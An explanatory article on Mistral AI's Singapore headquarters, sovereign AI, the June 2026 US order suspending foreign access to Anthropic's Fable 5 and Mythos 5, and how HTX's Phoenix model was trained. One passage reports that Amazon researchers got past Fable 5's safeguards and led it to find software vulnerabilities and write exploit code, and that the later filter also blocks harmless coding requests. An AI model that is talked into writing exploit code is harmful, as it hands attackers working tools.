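# Mistral's Singapore science hub and its sovereign AI work for government, manufacturing and robotics

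## What did Mistral open in Singapore?

On 20 November 2026 the French company Mistral AI opened an Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore. The office is also an "extended Science Hub", where staff will build AI models for the public sector, high-tech manufacturing and robotics. Mistral markets this work as sovereign AI, meaning that the country or organisation using the AI controls its data, models, computing power and operation. The company develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and other systems that read and write text, and is best known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

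### The company and its owners

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind. Guillaume Lample, the chief science officer, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, had worked on the LLaMA language models at Meta. According to Mistral's chronology, its first employee started on 5 June 2023, it released the model Mistral 7B on 27 September, and its hundredth employee joined a year later.

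According to *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Mistral raised 105 million euros within weeks of its founding, 385 million in December 2023 and 600 million in June 2024. It then raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025 and 3 billion in September 2026, bringing the total for the five rounds to about 5.8 billion euros.

ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print computer chips, supplied 1.3 billion euros of the 2025 round in return for about 11% of Mistral, and became its largest shareholder. Those figures imply a valuation of just under 12 billion euros. A year later Samsung Electronics co-led the 3 billion euro round with two investment funds, PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, at a valuation of about 21 billion euros. If ASML bought none of the new shares, its stake has since fallen to between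 9% and 10%. Cher (2026), in *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round*, reports that Mensch plans to use the money to speed up research, products and infrastructure.

On 19 November, on the eve of the Singapore opening, the German telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom announced that it was also investing 100 million euros in Mistral, according to *法國獨角獸 Mistral AI 設新加坡為亞太總部 擴編 200 人研發團隊* (方, 2026). That is roughly 0.5% of the company at September's valuation. Several of Mistral's investors are industrial companies of the kind it wants as clients. One of them, ASML, is already on Mistral's customer list, along with the French defence ministry and HTX, a Singaporean agency.

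### Open weights, and where a model runs

A language model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. Mistral's largest recent model, Mistral Large 4, which the company nicknamed *le Chonk* and released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Ang (2026), in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’*. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

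The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and a client sends each question over the internet to servers run by the developer or a partner cloud company. With an open-weight model, the client downloads the parameters and runs them on hardware it chooses, under a licence that sets out what it may do with them. The client can also train the model further on its own documents. It usually does not receive the original training data, so it could not rebuild the model from scratch.

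"Own hardware" can range from a single graphics card to a server with many AI chips, depending on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory and needs such a server. Mistral's robot-navigation model, Robostral Navigate, has 8 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card.

Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, lists three places where clients can run a model. They can run it on-premises, on machines they own or house, or in a virtual private cloud, a walled-off portion of a commercial cloud provider's data centre. Mistral can also host the model itself.

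On-premises machines may still be connected to the internet, but an air-gapped system is physically cut off from it and every other outside network. Nobody, including the supplier, can reach such a system remotely, so every update and repair has to be brought in by hand. Singapore's security agencies want models that work under such conditions. 方 reports that the Phoenix models Mistral built with HTX can run in physically isolated environments. Mistral says DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation, needed language models it could deploy entirely on-premises.

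### The four kinds of control

Mistral defines "sovereign AI" fairly precisely, although governments, consultants and vendors use the term loosely. In its 24 August announcement of a partnership with the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, Mistral (2026) wrote that sovereign AI keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". *法國AI獨角獸Mistral插旗新加坡 設立亞太總部搶攻主權AI商機* (方, 2026), which covers the Singapore opening, lists the same four parts as data, intelligence, compute and operational sovereignty.

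For example, a hospital might want a model to summarise patient records. Control over data means that the records stay within boundaries the hospital has set. Control over intelligence means that the hospital starts with an open-weight model, adapts it to its own records and vocabulary, and owns the result. Control over compute means that the hospital chooses the machines for training and inference (running the finished model to get answers), and the country whose law applies to them.

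Control over operations, the least obvious of the four, covers who deploys the system, sets its rules, monitors it and improves it. Mistral adds that the customer should not cede "the learning loop" to an outside platform. In this loop, doctors correct the summaries, the corrections become new training material, and the next version of the model is better as a result. Whoever runs the loop, whether the supplier or the hospital, accumulates the experience.

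The definition is about the customer's control, whereas most political talk of sovereignty is about a country's, so a private bank can have sovereign AI in this sense while the state around it has none. Under "compute", the definition requires only that the customer choose the infrastructure and the jurisdiction, not that it own the machines. A client that rents machines from Mistral in a place of its choosing would meet that requirement. Mistral's *Regional inference, open models, new compute*, a post from August 2026, acknowledges that control over where AI runs is only one part of sovereignty and lists control over the model as another.

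### A headquarters and an "extended Science Hub"

Mistral already had an office in Singapore before November 2026. The opening upgraded it to a headquarters with a research role. In a statement reported by IT之家, Singapore's Economic Development Board, the government agency that courts foreign investors, describes the new headquarters as an extended science centre for sovereign AI models in government, manufacturing and robotics.

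It is less clear what sort of models these will be. Ang writes of "frontier models", which normally means the most capable general models of their day. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l'IA souveraine* (2026) instead describes specialised models, which the Singapore staff would develop, train and deploy to suit the operating conditions and regulations of different Asia-Pacific countries. IT之家 also reports that the office will build custom models for government bodies and industrial clients. The narrower description fits Mistral's hiring better, since most of the people it is hiring will work directly with clients. The office seems unlikely to produce a successor to Mistral Large 4 itself, though its scientists may well contribute to one.

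The word "extended" also suggests that the hub is a branch of the research organisation in Paris. Built In's *Solution Operations Manager*, a job advertisement for the Singapore office, describes the role as the main operational link between the Singapore client team and global headquarters in Paris. The manager will adapt the company's standard procedures to local government purchasing cycles and to data residency rules, which dictate the country where data must stay. The manager will also plan headcount with headquarters and arrange for staff from other regions to join Singapore projects.

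Mensch says in a statement quoted by Le Monde Informatique that he wants Singapore to be a strategic base from which governments and companies across the region can keep ownership of their infrastructure and their "intelligence", the second of the four kinds of control.

### How many people work there

Four staff figures have been in circulation, and they count different things.

| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
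|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | about 40 | staff in Singapore | Young |
| End of 2026 | 100 | planned staff in Singapore | Young |
| 20 November 2026 | 100 or somewhat fewer | staff in the whole region | worked out from Ang and Le Monde Informatique |
| 2027 | 200 | planned staff in the whole region, most of them in Singapore | Young, Ang |

The figures for Singapore alone come from Young (2026), in *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles*. The 200 in the headline is the total staff Mistral wants in the region, including the people already there, so the number of new posts is closer to 100. Ang reports that Mistral will double its regional staff to 200, which implies that it had 100 in November. Le Monde Informatique says "more than double", which implies fewer. If the second report is right, Singapore had not yet reached the 100 that Mensch had planned for the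 end of the year, with six weeks left.

A fifth number comes from September, when Cher reported that Mistral would treble its Singapore headcount. This is probably the same plan as in May, because 100 people is 2.5 times 40, which rounds up to three.

The deadline is also vague. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is how 方 reads it. IT之家 says Mistral will pass 200 staff during 2027, which is far more plausible because the earlier deadline would require the company to double its regional staff in six weeks.

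### Engineers and scientists

Geoff Soon, Mistral's vice-president of revenue for Asia-Pacific, told Ang that "over 70%" of the Singapore team are forward-deployed engineers and scientists, and that almost all recent hires were in science and engineering. He told Young that the office is not a sales and marketing team and that the forward-deployed share is about 70%. Young's article applies that share to the posts Mistral plans to fill, while Ang's quotation is about current staff. Both can be true, but the headcounts differ, since 70% of today's staff would be at most about 70 people and 70% of 200 would be 140.

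A forward-deployed engineer works for the supplier but builds and runs the system directly with the client. The Economic Development Board's *OpenAI, NVIDIA and KPMG among major firms* describes the job as a hybrid of business and technical work, in which software engineers work with a company's own staff to solve its practical problems. Such an engineer might spend weeks learning how customs officers check a shipment, connect a model to the databases they use, and then watch where it fails. This arrangement is almost necessary for an air-gapped client, because staff in Paris can't log in to help.

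Other companies are also recruiting for this role. OpenAI, which is setting up a laboratory in Singapore, has agreed with the government to create more than 200 technical jobs there and to train forward-deployed engineers.

Soon argues that Mistral's people go deeper into the technology. He told Young that engineers at other firms typically only fine-tune models, which means briefly training a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour, while Mistral's recruits take part in development itself. "Scientists do the models, the engineers do the agentic capability," he said. Agentic capability is the ability to act as an agent, a system in which a model plans a task, uses tools such as search engines or company software to carry out each step, and adjusts its plan as results come in. For example, a scientist in Singapore might train a model on a ministry's documents, and an engineer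 would then build an agent that uses it to process applications.

The 70% figure doesn't show how much of the office's work is research, because it counts engineers and scientists together. In an office of 100 people, it could mean sixty engineers and ten scientists or the reverse, and only the second would look much like a science hub. Mistral's work for DSO better supports Soon's claim. In a customer story published by Mistral, a senior member of the laboratory's technical staff says the company's expertise in model architecture sped up DSO's own development. Such help with model design goes well beyond fine-tuning, although the account comes from a satisfied client in the supplier's publicity.

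Mistral may find it hard to staff the hub. Young reports that the company wants graduates of leading universities and an even split between local and international recruits. To fill the roles, Soon is counting on the engineers whom multinational manufacturers have drawn to Singapore over many years, but he acknowledges that some jobs will have to go to people from abroad.

### From a lost e-mail to a headquarters

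Mistral's connection with Singapore began in 2024 with an e-mail from the Ministry of Defence, Soon told Ang. Mistral was then six months old and had 20 people. The e-mail went to the spam folder, and a phone call followed to say that it was fairly important. His account fits a date early in the year, about six months after Mistral's first employee started work.

Mistral took longer to open an office. Mensch spoke of plans for one around the time he discussed a stock-market listing, according to Verdict's *Startup Mistral plans IPO*. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, confirmed the plan at a French-Singaporean technology forum, according to GovInsider's *Singapore deepens cooperation with France in AI and quantum computing*. She also announced a memorandum between Mistral and ST Engineering, a Singaporean defence and engineering group. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral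 is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* later described the office as recently established.

Most of the agreements since then have been with the state or with large Singaporean companies. HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, develops technology for the police, civil defence and other public safety services under the Ministry of Home Affairs. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) also signed up. It has since extended its work with Mistral to AI agents and drone navigation, according to ASEAN TechSec's *DSTA and Mistral expand collaboration on AI agents and drone navigation*. On the commercial side, Mitchell (2026), in *Mistral AI deepens Singapore push with HTX & Singtel*, reports collaborations with the telecommunications company Singtel, the IT services firm NCS and ST Engineering. The main steps, in order:

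- 2024: Singapore's Ministry of Defence contacts Mistral (Ang).
- 2025: Mistral begins its work with DSO (方) and announces joint projects with DSTA (ASEAN TechSec).
- November 2025: HTX and Mistral sign a memorandum of understanding, and Mistral promises faster growth of its Singapore office (HTX).
- April 2026: The two sign a master agreement that builds on the memorandum (HTX (2026)).
- May 2026: Mistral has about 40 staff in Singapore and plans for 100 by the end of the year (Young).
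- September 2026: Mistral raises 3 billion euros and repeats its plan to expand in Singapore (Cher).
- 20 November 2026: The regional headquarters and extended Science Hub open (Ang).

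## Why would Asia-Pacific governments want control over AI?

Geoff Soon, who is in charge of Mistral's revenue in Asia-Pacific, argues that governments in the region want control over AI for competitiveness, cyber security and defence. He has a commercial interest in their wanting it. All three reasons involve the same worry, that a government relying on a foreign company's model could lose access to it because of another government's decision. In June 2026 the United States made such a decision about two American models, and reversed it within three weeks.

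### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for institutions that search software for security flaws.

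On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its older models available.

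Users in Asia lost access to Anthropic's top-tier models, as did users elsewhere. Amazon's cloud division, which also offers Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (The Express Tribune). *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had obtained access to Mythos through Glasswing. China, including Hong Kong, was little affected because Anthropic does not offer its models there.

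Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a discovery by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that it then gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and they found the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic opposed the order and so had a strong incentive to play down the finding by Amazon's researchers.

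On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It is less certain when Asian institutions regained Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its international Glasswing partners with the government, and the next day it announced the return of both models in a one-line update that did not mention those partners.

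### How much the cut-off proves

Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips for years, but this was the first time any government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. The order made no exception for allies. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) describes agitation among allied countries that had relied heavily on American AI and now saw that the United States could cut them off whenever it chose.

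This could plausibly happen again. The Standard's *Mythos and the fight over America's most powerful AI* describes two camps in Washington. One wants to spread American models as widely as possible so that the United States sets the rules for AI. The other wants to hold back the most powerful models for fear that hackers will use them against banks and hospitals. The investor Marc Andreessen, who favours wide release, conceded that his side was losing. The rules were still unclear after the reversal, so a ministry in Jakarta or Seoul can't predict which model it might lose access to, or for how long.

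The damage in June was small, though. The two models were three days old, so few people can have come to depend on them, and a ministry using an older Claude model would have noticed no change. In *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), Mensch called the episode "a validation" of Mistral's warnings to customers to own their technology, so that nobody could turn it off "from one day to another". The episode showed that an American order can take effect within hours, but not what would happen if the order covered a model that a health service or tax office had used for two years.

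*Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a commentary from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, notes that a failed chatbot merely frustrates a bank customer, but the stakes can be higher in healthcare and public services. An open-weight model on the government's own machines is good protection in these cases because no foreign authority can delete it remotely.

Such a model is much less useful against exclusion, where a government never gets the best models. Even if every Singapore ministry had been running a Mistral model on its servers in June, the country would still have lost Fable 5. In August, Nolan judged that Mistral's models could not compete with the most advanced American systems, or even with some Chinese ones. Soon's argument is therefore strongest where a government mainly needs a dependable model rather than the most capable one.

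### Competitiveness

The economic argument depends on the assumptions that AI will matter to most industries and that countries without a secure supply will fall behind. Gordon reports that Sung Kim, founder of the Korean AI start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" at a press conference four days after the order and urged South Korea to become as self-reliant as it could.

Foreign control of AI could hurt an economy in two ways. The simpler one is loss of access. If a Malaysian chip-packaging firm and its American competitor both design their production lines with the same American model, an order like June's that in practice affected only foreigners would slow only the Malaysian firm. The other harm builds gradually, because a company that always rents its AI pays whatever the supplier charges and may also leave the learning loop to the supplier. 方 reports that Mensch made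 this second argument in a statement on the opening, saying that governments and companies that keep control of their infrastructure and intelligence can turn it into long-term economic value and industrial competitiveness.

There is some evidence that dependence is expensive, but evidence that an economy grows faster because it controls its own models is much harder to find. Gordon reports that in June, Fable 5 cost 50 dollars per million tokens of output, about fourteen times the 3.48 dollars for V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is an argument for cheap open models from any country, and a company can use one even if its government has no AI policy.

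Sovereignty can also be expensive. Techgoondu (2026), a Singaporean technology site, reports that the consulting firm Oxford Economics estimates overly restrictive AI sovereignty policies could cost Singapore 29.1 billion Singapore dollars in direct investment. By 2035, they could also reduce its GDP by 23.5 billion US dollars, or 3.2%. Henry Worthington of Oxford Economics accepts that governments may set their own standards and security rules, but says most countries can't reach the technological capabilities that AI on this scale requires.

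The Oxford Economics forecast looks nine years ahead and depends heavily on which policies count as "overly restrictive". More importantly, it is about restrictive policies. A law that forced every bank in Singapore to keep its data and models in the country could well drive investment away. The forecast is therefore a good argument against compulsory sovereignty, but it has little bearing on the voluntary kind that Mistral sells, because a ministry that buys a model and runs it in its own server room doesn't restrict anyone else.

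At a conference on 17 June, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed DEFA, a planned digital trade agreement that would let data move between Southeast Asian countries even though their laws differ. She said that airports are of little use unless aircraft can fly between them (Teo (2026), *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*). A small trading economy's competitiveness depends at least as much on such links as on what it keeps at home.

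### Cyber security

Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, who also coordinates national security, made his case for sovereign AI on 28 April, six weeks before the American order, in *Opening ceremony of the Milipol Tech X Summit 2026* (Shanmugam, 2026). He began by saying that some new models can find zero-day vulnerabilities by themselves and chain them together into sophisticated attacks. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Shanmugam warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation could fall from months to hours, which would leave defenders almost no time to react.

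In 2025 the cyberespionage group UNC3886 attacked Singapore's four major telecommunications companies. The government's response, Operation Cyber Guardian, took 11 months, which showed how slow defence can be. Shanmugam expects such groups to be among the quickest to use advanced AI because the most capable attackers also have the most resources, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences*.

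He then said Singapore needs sovereign infrastructure, trusted partners, and the ability to build and deploy models "under our control". Without these, he said, "sovereignty is affected". His examples were NGINE, the computing system that HTX built for the Home Affairs ministry, and the Phoenix models that HTX made with Mistral.

Shanmugam did not explain how having its own model would help Singapore against a faster attacker. He said the Phoenix model already in use helps officers make sense of complex information, which is useful but isn't cyber defence. But defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before an attacker arrives. If attackers need only hours, a defender who loses that tool for 19 days is badly exposed. The search also produces a list of the network's weak points, which no security agency would want to send to a company abroad. Ang reports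 that Mistral and HTX included AI for cyber security in their memorandum of November 2025.

However, the models best at finding flaws have been American and closed, and Washington restricted those models. A defender with full control of a weaker model may still lose to an attacker with a stronger one. Governments in the region have acted as if they believe this. Japan suggested after the order that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, according to Gordon. On 12 June, the day of the order, a Singaporean agency signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to access frontier models for safety and security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Even NGINE, which Shanmugam called sovereign, came from a partnership between Singapore's ST Engineering and three American companies, Google,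 NVIDIA and Nutanix.

Proponents can partly answer this with Anthropic's own tests. If weaker models could find the flaws in the Amazon report, a good open-weight model can do at least some routine defensive work, and can keep doing it whatever Washington decides. The sensible policy for a government is probably to use its own model for sensitive systems and everyday checks, and the strongest American models for as long as it has access to them.

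### Defence

Armed forces have the best case for controlling the AI they use. Mistral (2026) says it is developing models with Singapore's Ministry of Defence and its technology organisations, DSTA and DSO, to support military decisions in areas such as mission planning. A planning model might need data on where units are, what they can do and what commanders intend. If it runs on a foreign company's servers, that information leaves the country. The supplier's government could also cut off the service at the start of a crisis, when the two countries' interests may diverge.

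Fortune (2026) reports that when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Fable 5 was returning, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. An American official could reasonably want that, but a foreign general would have to ask how that alignment affects the model's advice.

Mensch had made a similar argument to the French National Assembly in May. According to Nolan, he warned that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state", and that France must not let foreign models become embedded in its armed forces, because the dependence would be "irreparable". The warning makes sense, since an army that has built its software, training and procedures around one model would find it very hard to switch. In Singapore, however, Mistral is the foreign supplier.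 Mistral would reply that DSO, which wants to be self-reliant, can hold the models itself, so France could stop the updates and call the engineers home but could not take back models already installed.

Singapore's air force has for decades flown American fighters that depend on American parts and software. Depending on AI hosted abroad could be riskier for two reasons. An embargo would cut off a hosted model at once, whereas an air force with spare parts in its stores can keep flying for some time. A company that hosts a planning model might also see the plan for each mission, which a supplier of aircraft doesn't.

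Gatra Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in the institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order could lead to a more divided market, with limited public models, stronger ones for trusted users, and sovereign or classified models for national security. Singapore's defence ministry contacted Mistral two years before the June order, so the order can't have prompted its interest.

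### Which governments want control

Government spending is a better guide to demand than conference speeches, and across Asia it goes to quite different things. Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* surveys the region just after the order. South Korea treats sovereign AI as industrial strategy and had chosen five teams for a national model programme, including Naver Cloud, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. India's state programme first helped companies get access to AI services, then turned to building local infrastructure, and has secured more than 38,000 AI chips. In Japan, large companies such as NTT and Fujitsu have done most of the work, and they care more about using AI in business than about sovereignty.

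Southeast Asia, the region around Mistral's new headquarters, has done less. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, an open model for the region's languages, and companies in Indonesia and Malaysia have their own models. Thailand instead has a programme worth about 50 million dollars to give five million citizens premium AI tools for a year, which doesn't give the government any control over those tools.

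Worldwide demand for open models is strong, but it is not the same as demand for sovereignty. In the week before the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform that offers many different models, all came from Chinese companies. Gordon attributes the popularity of Chinese open models in developing countries to their balance of price and performance. Someone who uses a Chinese model through an online platform has no more control over it than an Anthropic customer has over Claude.

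Singapore's politicians don't all agree either. In May, a month before the order, the opposition politician Kenneth Tiong criticised an official economic review for leaving out the risk of losing access to frontier AI. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) reports that he drew on Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Leicht expects security fears, a shortage of computing power and American strategic interests to combine to restrict access. Tiong favoured responses including stronger cyber and biological security, which would weaken the case for restrictions, and large new data centres, which would ease the shortage. Both are ways to keep access to American models rather than replace them.

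After the order, Tiong asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier AI and how it would secure that access. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied in writing on 7 July that frontier models help with specific tasks such as advanced research and cyber security, but that such tasks make up a small share of demand. It said capable models are already available for most industry, government and research uses. The ministry planned to be realistic about export controls and to keep a range of models from several providers.

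Teo, who heads the ministry, was less enthusiastic than Shanmugam. She had said three weeks earlier that sovereignty matters, but that very few countries can build, own and maintain every layer of AI. She would judge a supplier by performance, price, security and resilience, not nationality, which makes being European less of an advantage for Mistral. But she also wants every buyer to know what it would do if a service disappeared, and running a model on the buyer's own machines is a good safeguard against that.

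The two ministers can both be right, because they are responsible for different systems. Teo herself said that an organisation's systems need different degrees of protection. Control matters a lot to the police and the armed forces, because they handle secrets and have to keep operating during a crisis. A ministry that wants small businesses to use AI mostly needs it to be good and cheap. Soon's claim about "governments" fits the security agencies well, which probably helps explain why they were Mistral's first public clients in Singapore. The evidence that economic ministries in the region want the same thing is much weaker, with South Korea and India as the main exceptions.

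### Are national models worth the money?

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Asia's efforts to build sovereign models may be futile, and that governments should instead spend the money on infrastructure for deploying AI. SEA-LION supports her argument. It covers languages from Indonesian to Khmer, but Asia Tech Review finds that it lags significantly behind the best international models, and suggests that many governments in the region may not prioritize such projects. If officials use foreign models because they work better, having a national model doesn't give the government control over the AI it relies on.

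Mistral's defenders can reply that clients adapt a model someone else has already paid to train and spend the rest of their money on machines and engineers, which is close to what Thorbecke recommends. The digital ministry's reply to Tiong also supports their case. If capable models are enough for most purposes, a government loses little by being some months behind the frontier and can choose the model it controls. This defence doesn't extend to a country that trains a large model from scratch mainly for prestige.

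Infrastructure also does not bring independence by itself. Gerut (2026) points out in *'Getting control where we can'* that Europe's plans still depend on chips from abroad, and the same is true of a data centre in Johor. A government that followed Thorbecke's advice would still have to decide whose models to run in its new data centres.

Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, objects to countries seeking control over AI separately. It argues that middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, are stronger together. If ten countries each adapt their own model, they pay ten times for similar work, and each negotiates with its suppliers alone. Shanmugam would accept part of this. He said in April that very little of what he had described could be done in isolation, and he thanked France for its partnership.

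Singapore and France would both like an alternative to American and Chinese technology, but Singapore's work with Mistral is cooperation between a supplier and its clients. Indonesia gets nothing from a model that Mistral adapts for Singapore's police, and would have to pay for its own. SEA-LION is closer to the cooperation Chatham House has in mind, because Singapore pays for it and its neighbours can use it freely, although so far it is the weaker product.

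## How was the Phoenix model built for Singapore's public safety services?

HTX and Mistral built Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium by training one of Mistral's general models on about 1.3 trillion more tokens, with extra weight on Singapore and the languages of Southeast Asia. The model has 123 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. It serves Singapore's public safety services, known collectively as the Home Team.

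Phoenix is the best-documented of Mistral's projects in Singapore. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, training and test results in detail. HTX paid for the work and employs 19 of the 27 core contributors, and the other eight work for Mistral.

### Why HTX wanted its own model

According to Giam's *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact* (2026), HTX uses commercial clouds for less sensitive work but wants to keep law-enforcement data under its own control. The machines for the sensitive work are air-gapped and have no web search, according to Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026). A chatbot on these machines can't look up a rule that was missing from its training data, so HTX wanted Singapore's law, policy and official vocabulary in the model's weights.

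Commercial models were a poor fit. For example, a firefighter researching something specific to the Singapore Civil Defence Force would be very unlikely to find it with an off-the-shelf chatbot (Giam, 2025, *HTXplains*). HTX's chief executive, Chan Tsan, adds that social norms and tolerance for risk differ between countries.

An air-gapped model doesn't strictly need to store its knowledge in its weights, however. HTX could copy the statute book onto the isolated network and have the model search it before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Giam (2026), in *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, reports that HTX designed Phoenix to work without retrieval, and says this makes its answers more accurate and reliable. That is doubtful for the wording of laws, because someone can replace a file on a server the day Parliament amends an act, whereas the weights hold the old version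 until the next round of training. The model's recall is also far from exact. When Ray and colleagues prompted Phoenix to reproduce Singapore statutes word for word, it scored 0.619 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Knowledge in the weights helps more with understanding the question. An officer may write in abbreviations or mix English with Malay, and a search for the wrong term finds nothing. Ray and colleagues claim, more modestly, that a model needs an accurate memory even when it has retrieval, because an accurate memory makes it less likely to invent an answer. That seems right, and it suggests that HTX would do best with both knowledge in the weights and retrieval.

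HTX also wanted to learn how to build a model, and it would have learned much less by buying a finished one. Ray and colleagues say that building Phoenix develops lasting local expertise in multilingual data preparation, continued pretraining and safety.

### From the first contract to the master agreement

Work began in March 2025, according to Mistral AI. On 26 May HTX (2025) announced a contract with Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral would contribute expertise in training language models and help build the Phoenix family. Microsoft would provide the technology platform and help HTX fine-tune Phi-4-multimodal, one of Microsoft's small models.

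A first version of Phoenix existed by then. According to the May announcement, it had been pretrained on Home Team and Singaporean material and on ten languages, although Giam mentioned eight in a July 2025 article. This model was probably an early version of Phoenix 1.0 Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that Giam says HTX released in early 2026.

The November 2025 memorandum extended the partnership to robots, video analysis, cyber security and fire safety. HTX said one aim was a system that checks architects' plans against the fire rules. The master agreement followed on 28 April 2026 at the Milipol TechX Summit, where HTX also unveiled Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium. The model was already finished by then, so the agreement mostly concerns later work. HTX said that under the agreement, Mistral will supply a toolkit for HTX's developers and infrastructure for running and fine-tuning models.

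In the May 2025 announcement, HTX also looked forward to being able to train language models from scratch. Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium gets most of its general ability from Mistral's earlier training, so it was not trained from scratch.

### The starting model

The team began with a base checkpoint of Mistral Medium 3.1, a saved copy of the model that can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. It then trained the model in five stages:

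| Stage | Tokens | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | regional languages and knowledge |
| Long-context extension | 250 billion | long documents |
| Instruction tuning | about 16 billion | answering questions and requests |
| Domain training | about 22 billion | Singapore's laws, policies and scenes |
| Preference training | 5 billion | helpfulness and style of the answers |

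The language part of Phoenix is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its attention mechanism lets the model use earlier tokens to predict the next one, so the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. Phoenix has 96 "query heads" that search these lists for different kinds of connection, but only 8 sets of keys and values, so 12 heads share each set. Sharing cuts the memory these lists need to a twelfth of what 96 separate sets would take, which matters when dozens of officers use the model at once.

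A separate vision encoder, a network with 2 billion parameters, handles images. It cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the system merges each square of four patches into one. A photograph of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels becomes 40 × 40 = 1,600 tokens, about as many as 1,200 English words would take up. A small adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language part can use.

### A trillion new tokens

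Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large new body of text and images, to add knowledge and languages. As in the original training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. The training program then calculates a loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Suppose a passage mentions Toa Payoh, a housing estate in Singapore, and each word is one token. If the model gives "Payoh" a probability of 5% after "Toa", the loss is 3.0, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Payoh" more likely there. Once the probability reaches 90%, the loss is only 0.1 and there is little left to correct. Over a trillion tokens, the model learns place names, grammar and facts this way.

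The main danger is catastrophic forgetting. Learning Tamil grammar changes parameters that the model also uses for algebra, and if the new data contains no algebra, the loss doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at it. Ray and colleagues therefore included replay data, a portion of the model's original pretraining data. Access to this data is a benefit of working with the developer. A client that had only downloaded an open-weight model would usually have to guess what the original data looked like and find a substitute.

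Multilingual text in 12 languages makes up 53% of the mixture, or about 530 billion tokens. Passages that combine text and images account for 11%. For the new material, the team looked for sources absent from the starting model's training. Because its computing budget was fixed, it used classifiers to grade documents as low, medium or high quality and chose from the high-quality ones. It also removed exact and near duplicates.

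After removing accidental duplicates, the team deliberately repeated some sources. By default, each source appeared about once in training, but Singapore's legislation appeared up to four times and a few highly specialised collections even more often. Repetition was needed because even an act of 50,000 tokens, repeated four times, makes up only one five-millionth of a trillion tokens. The team also cut back Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

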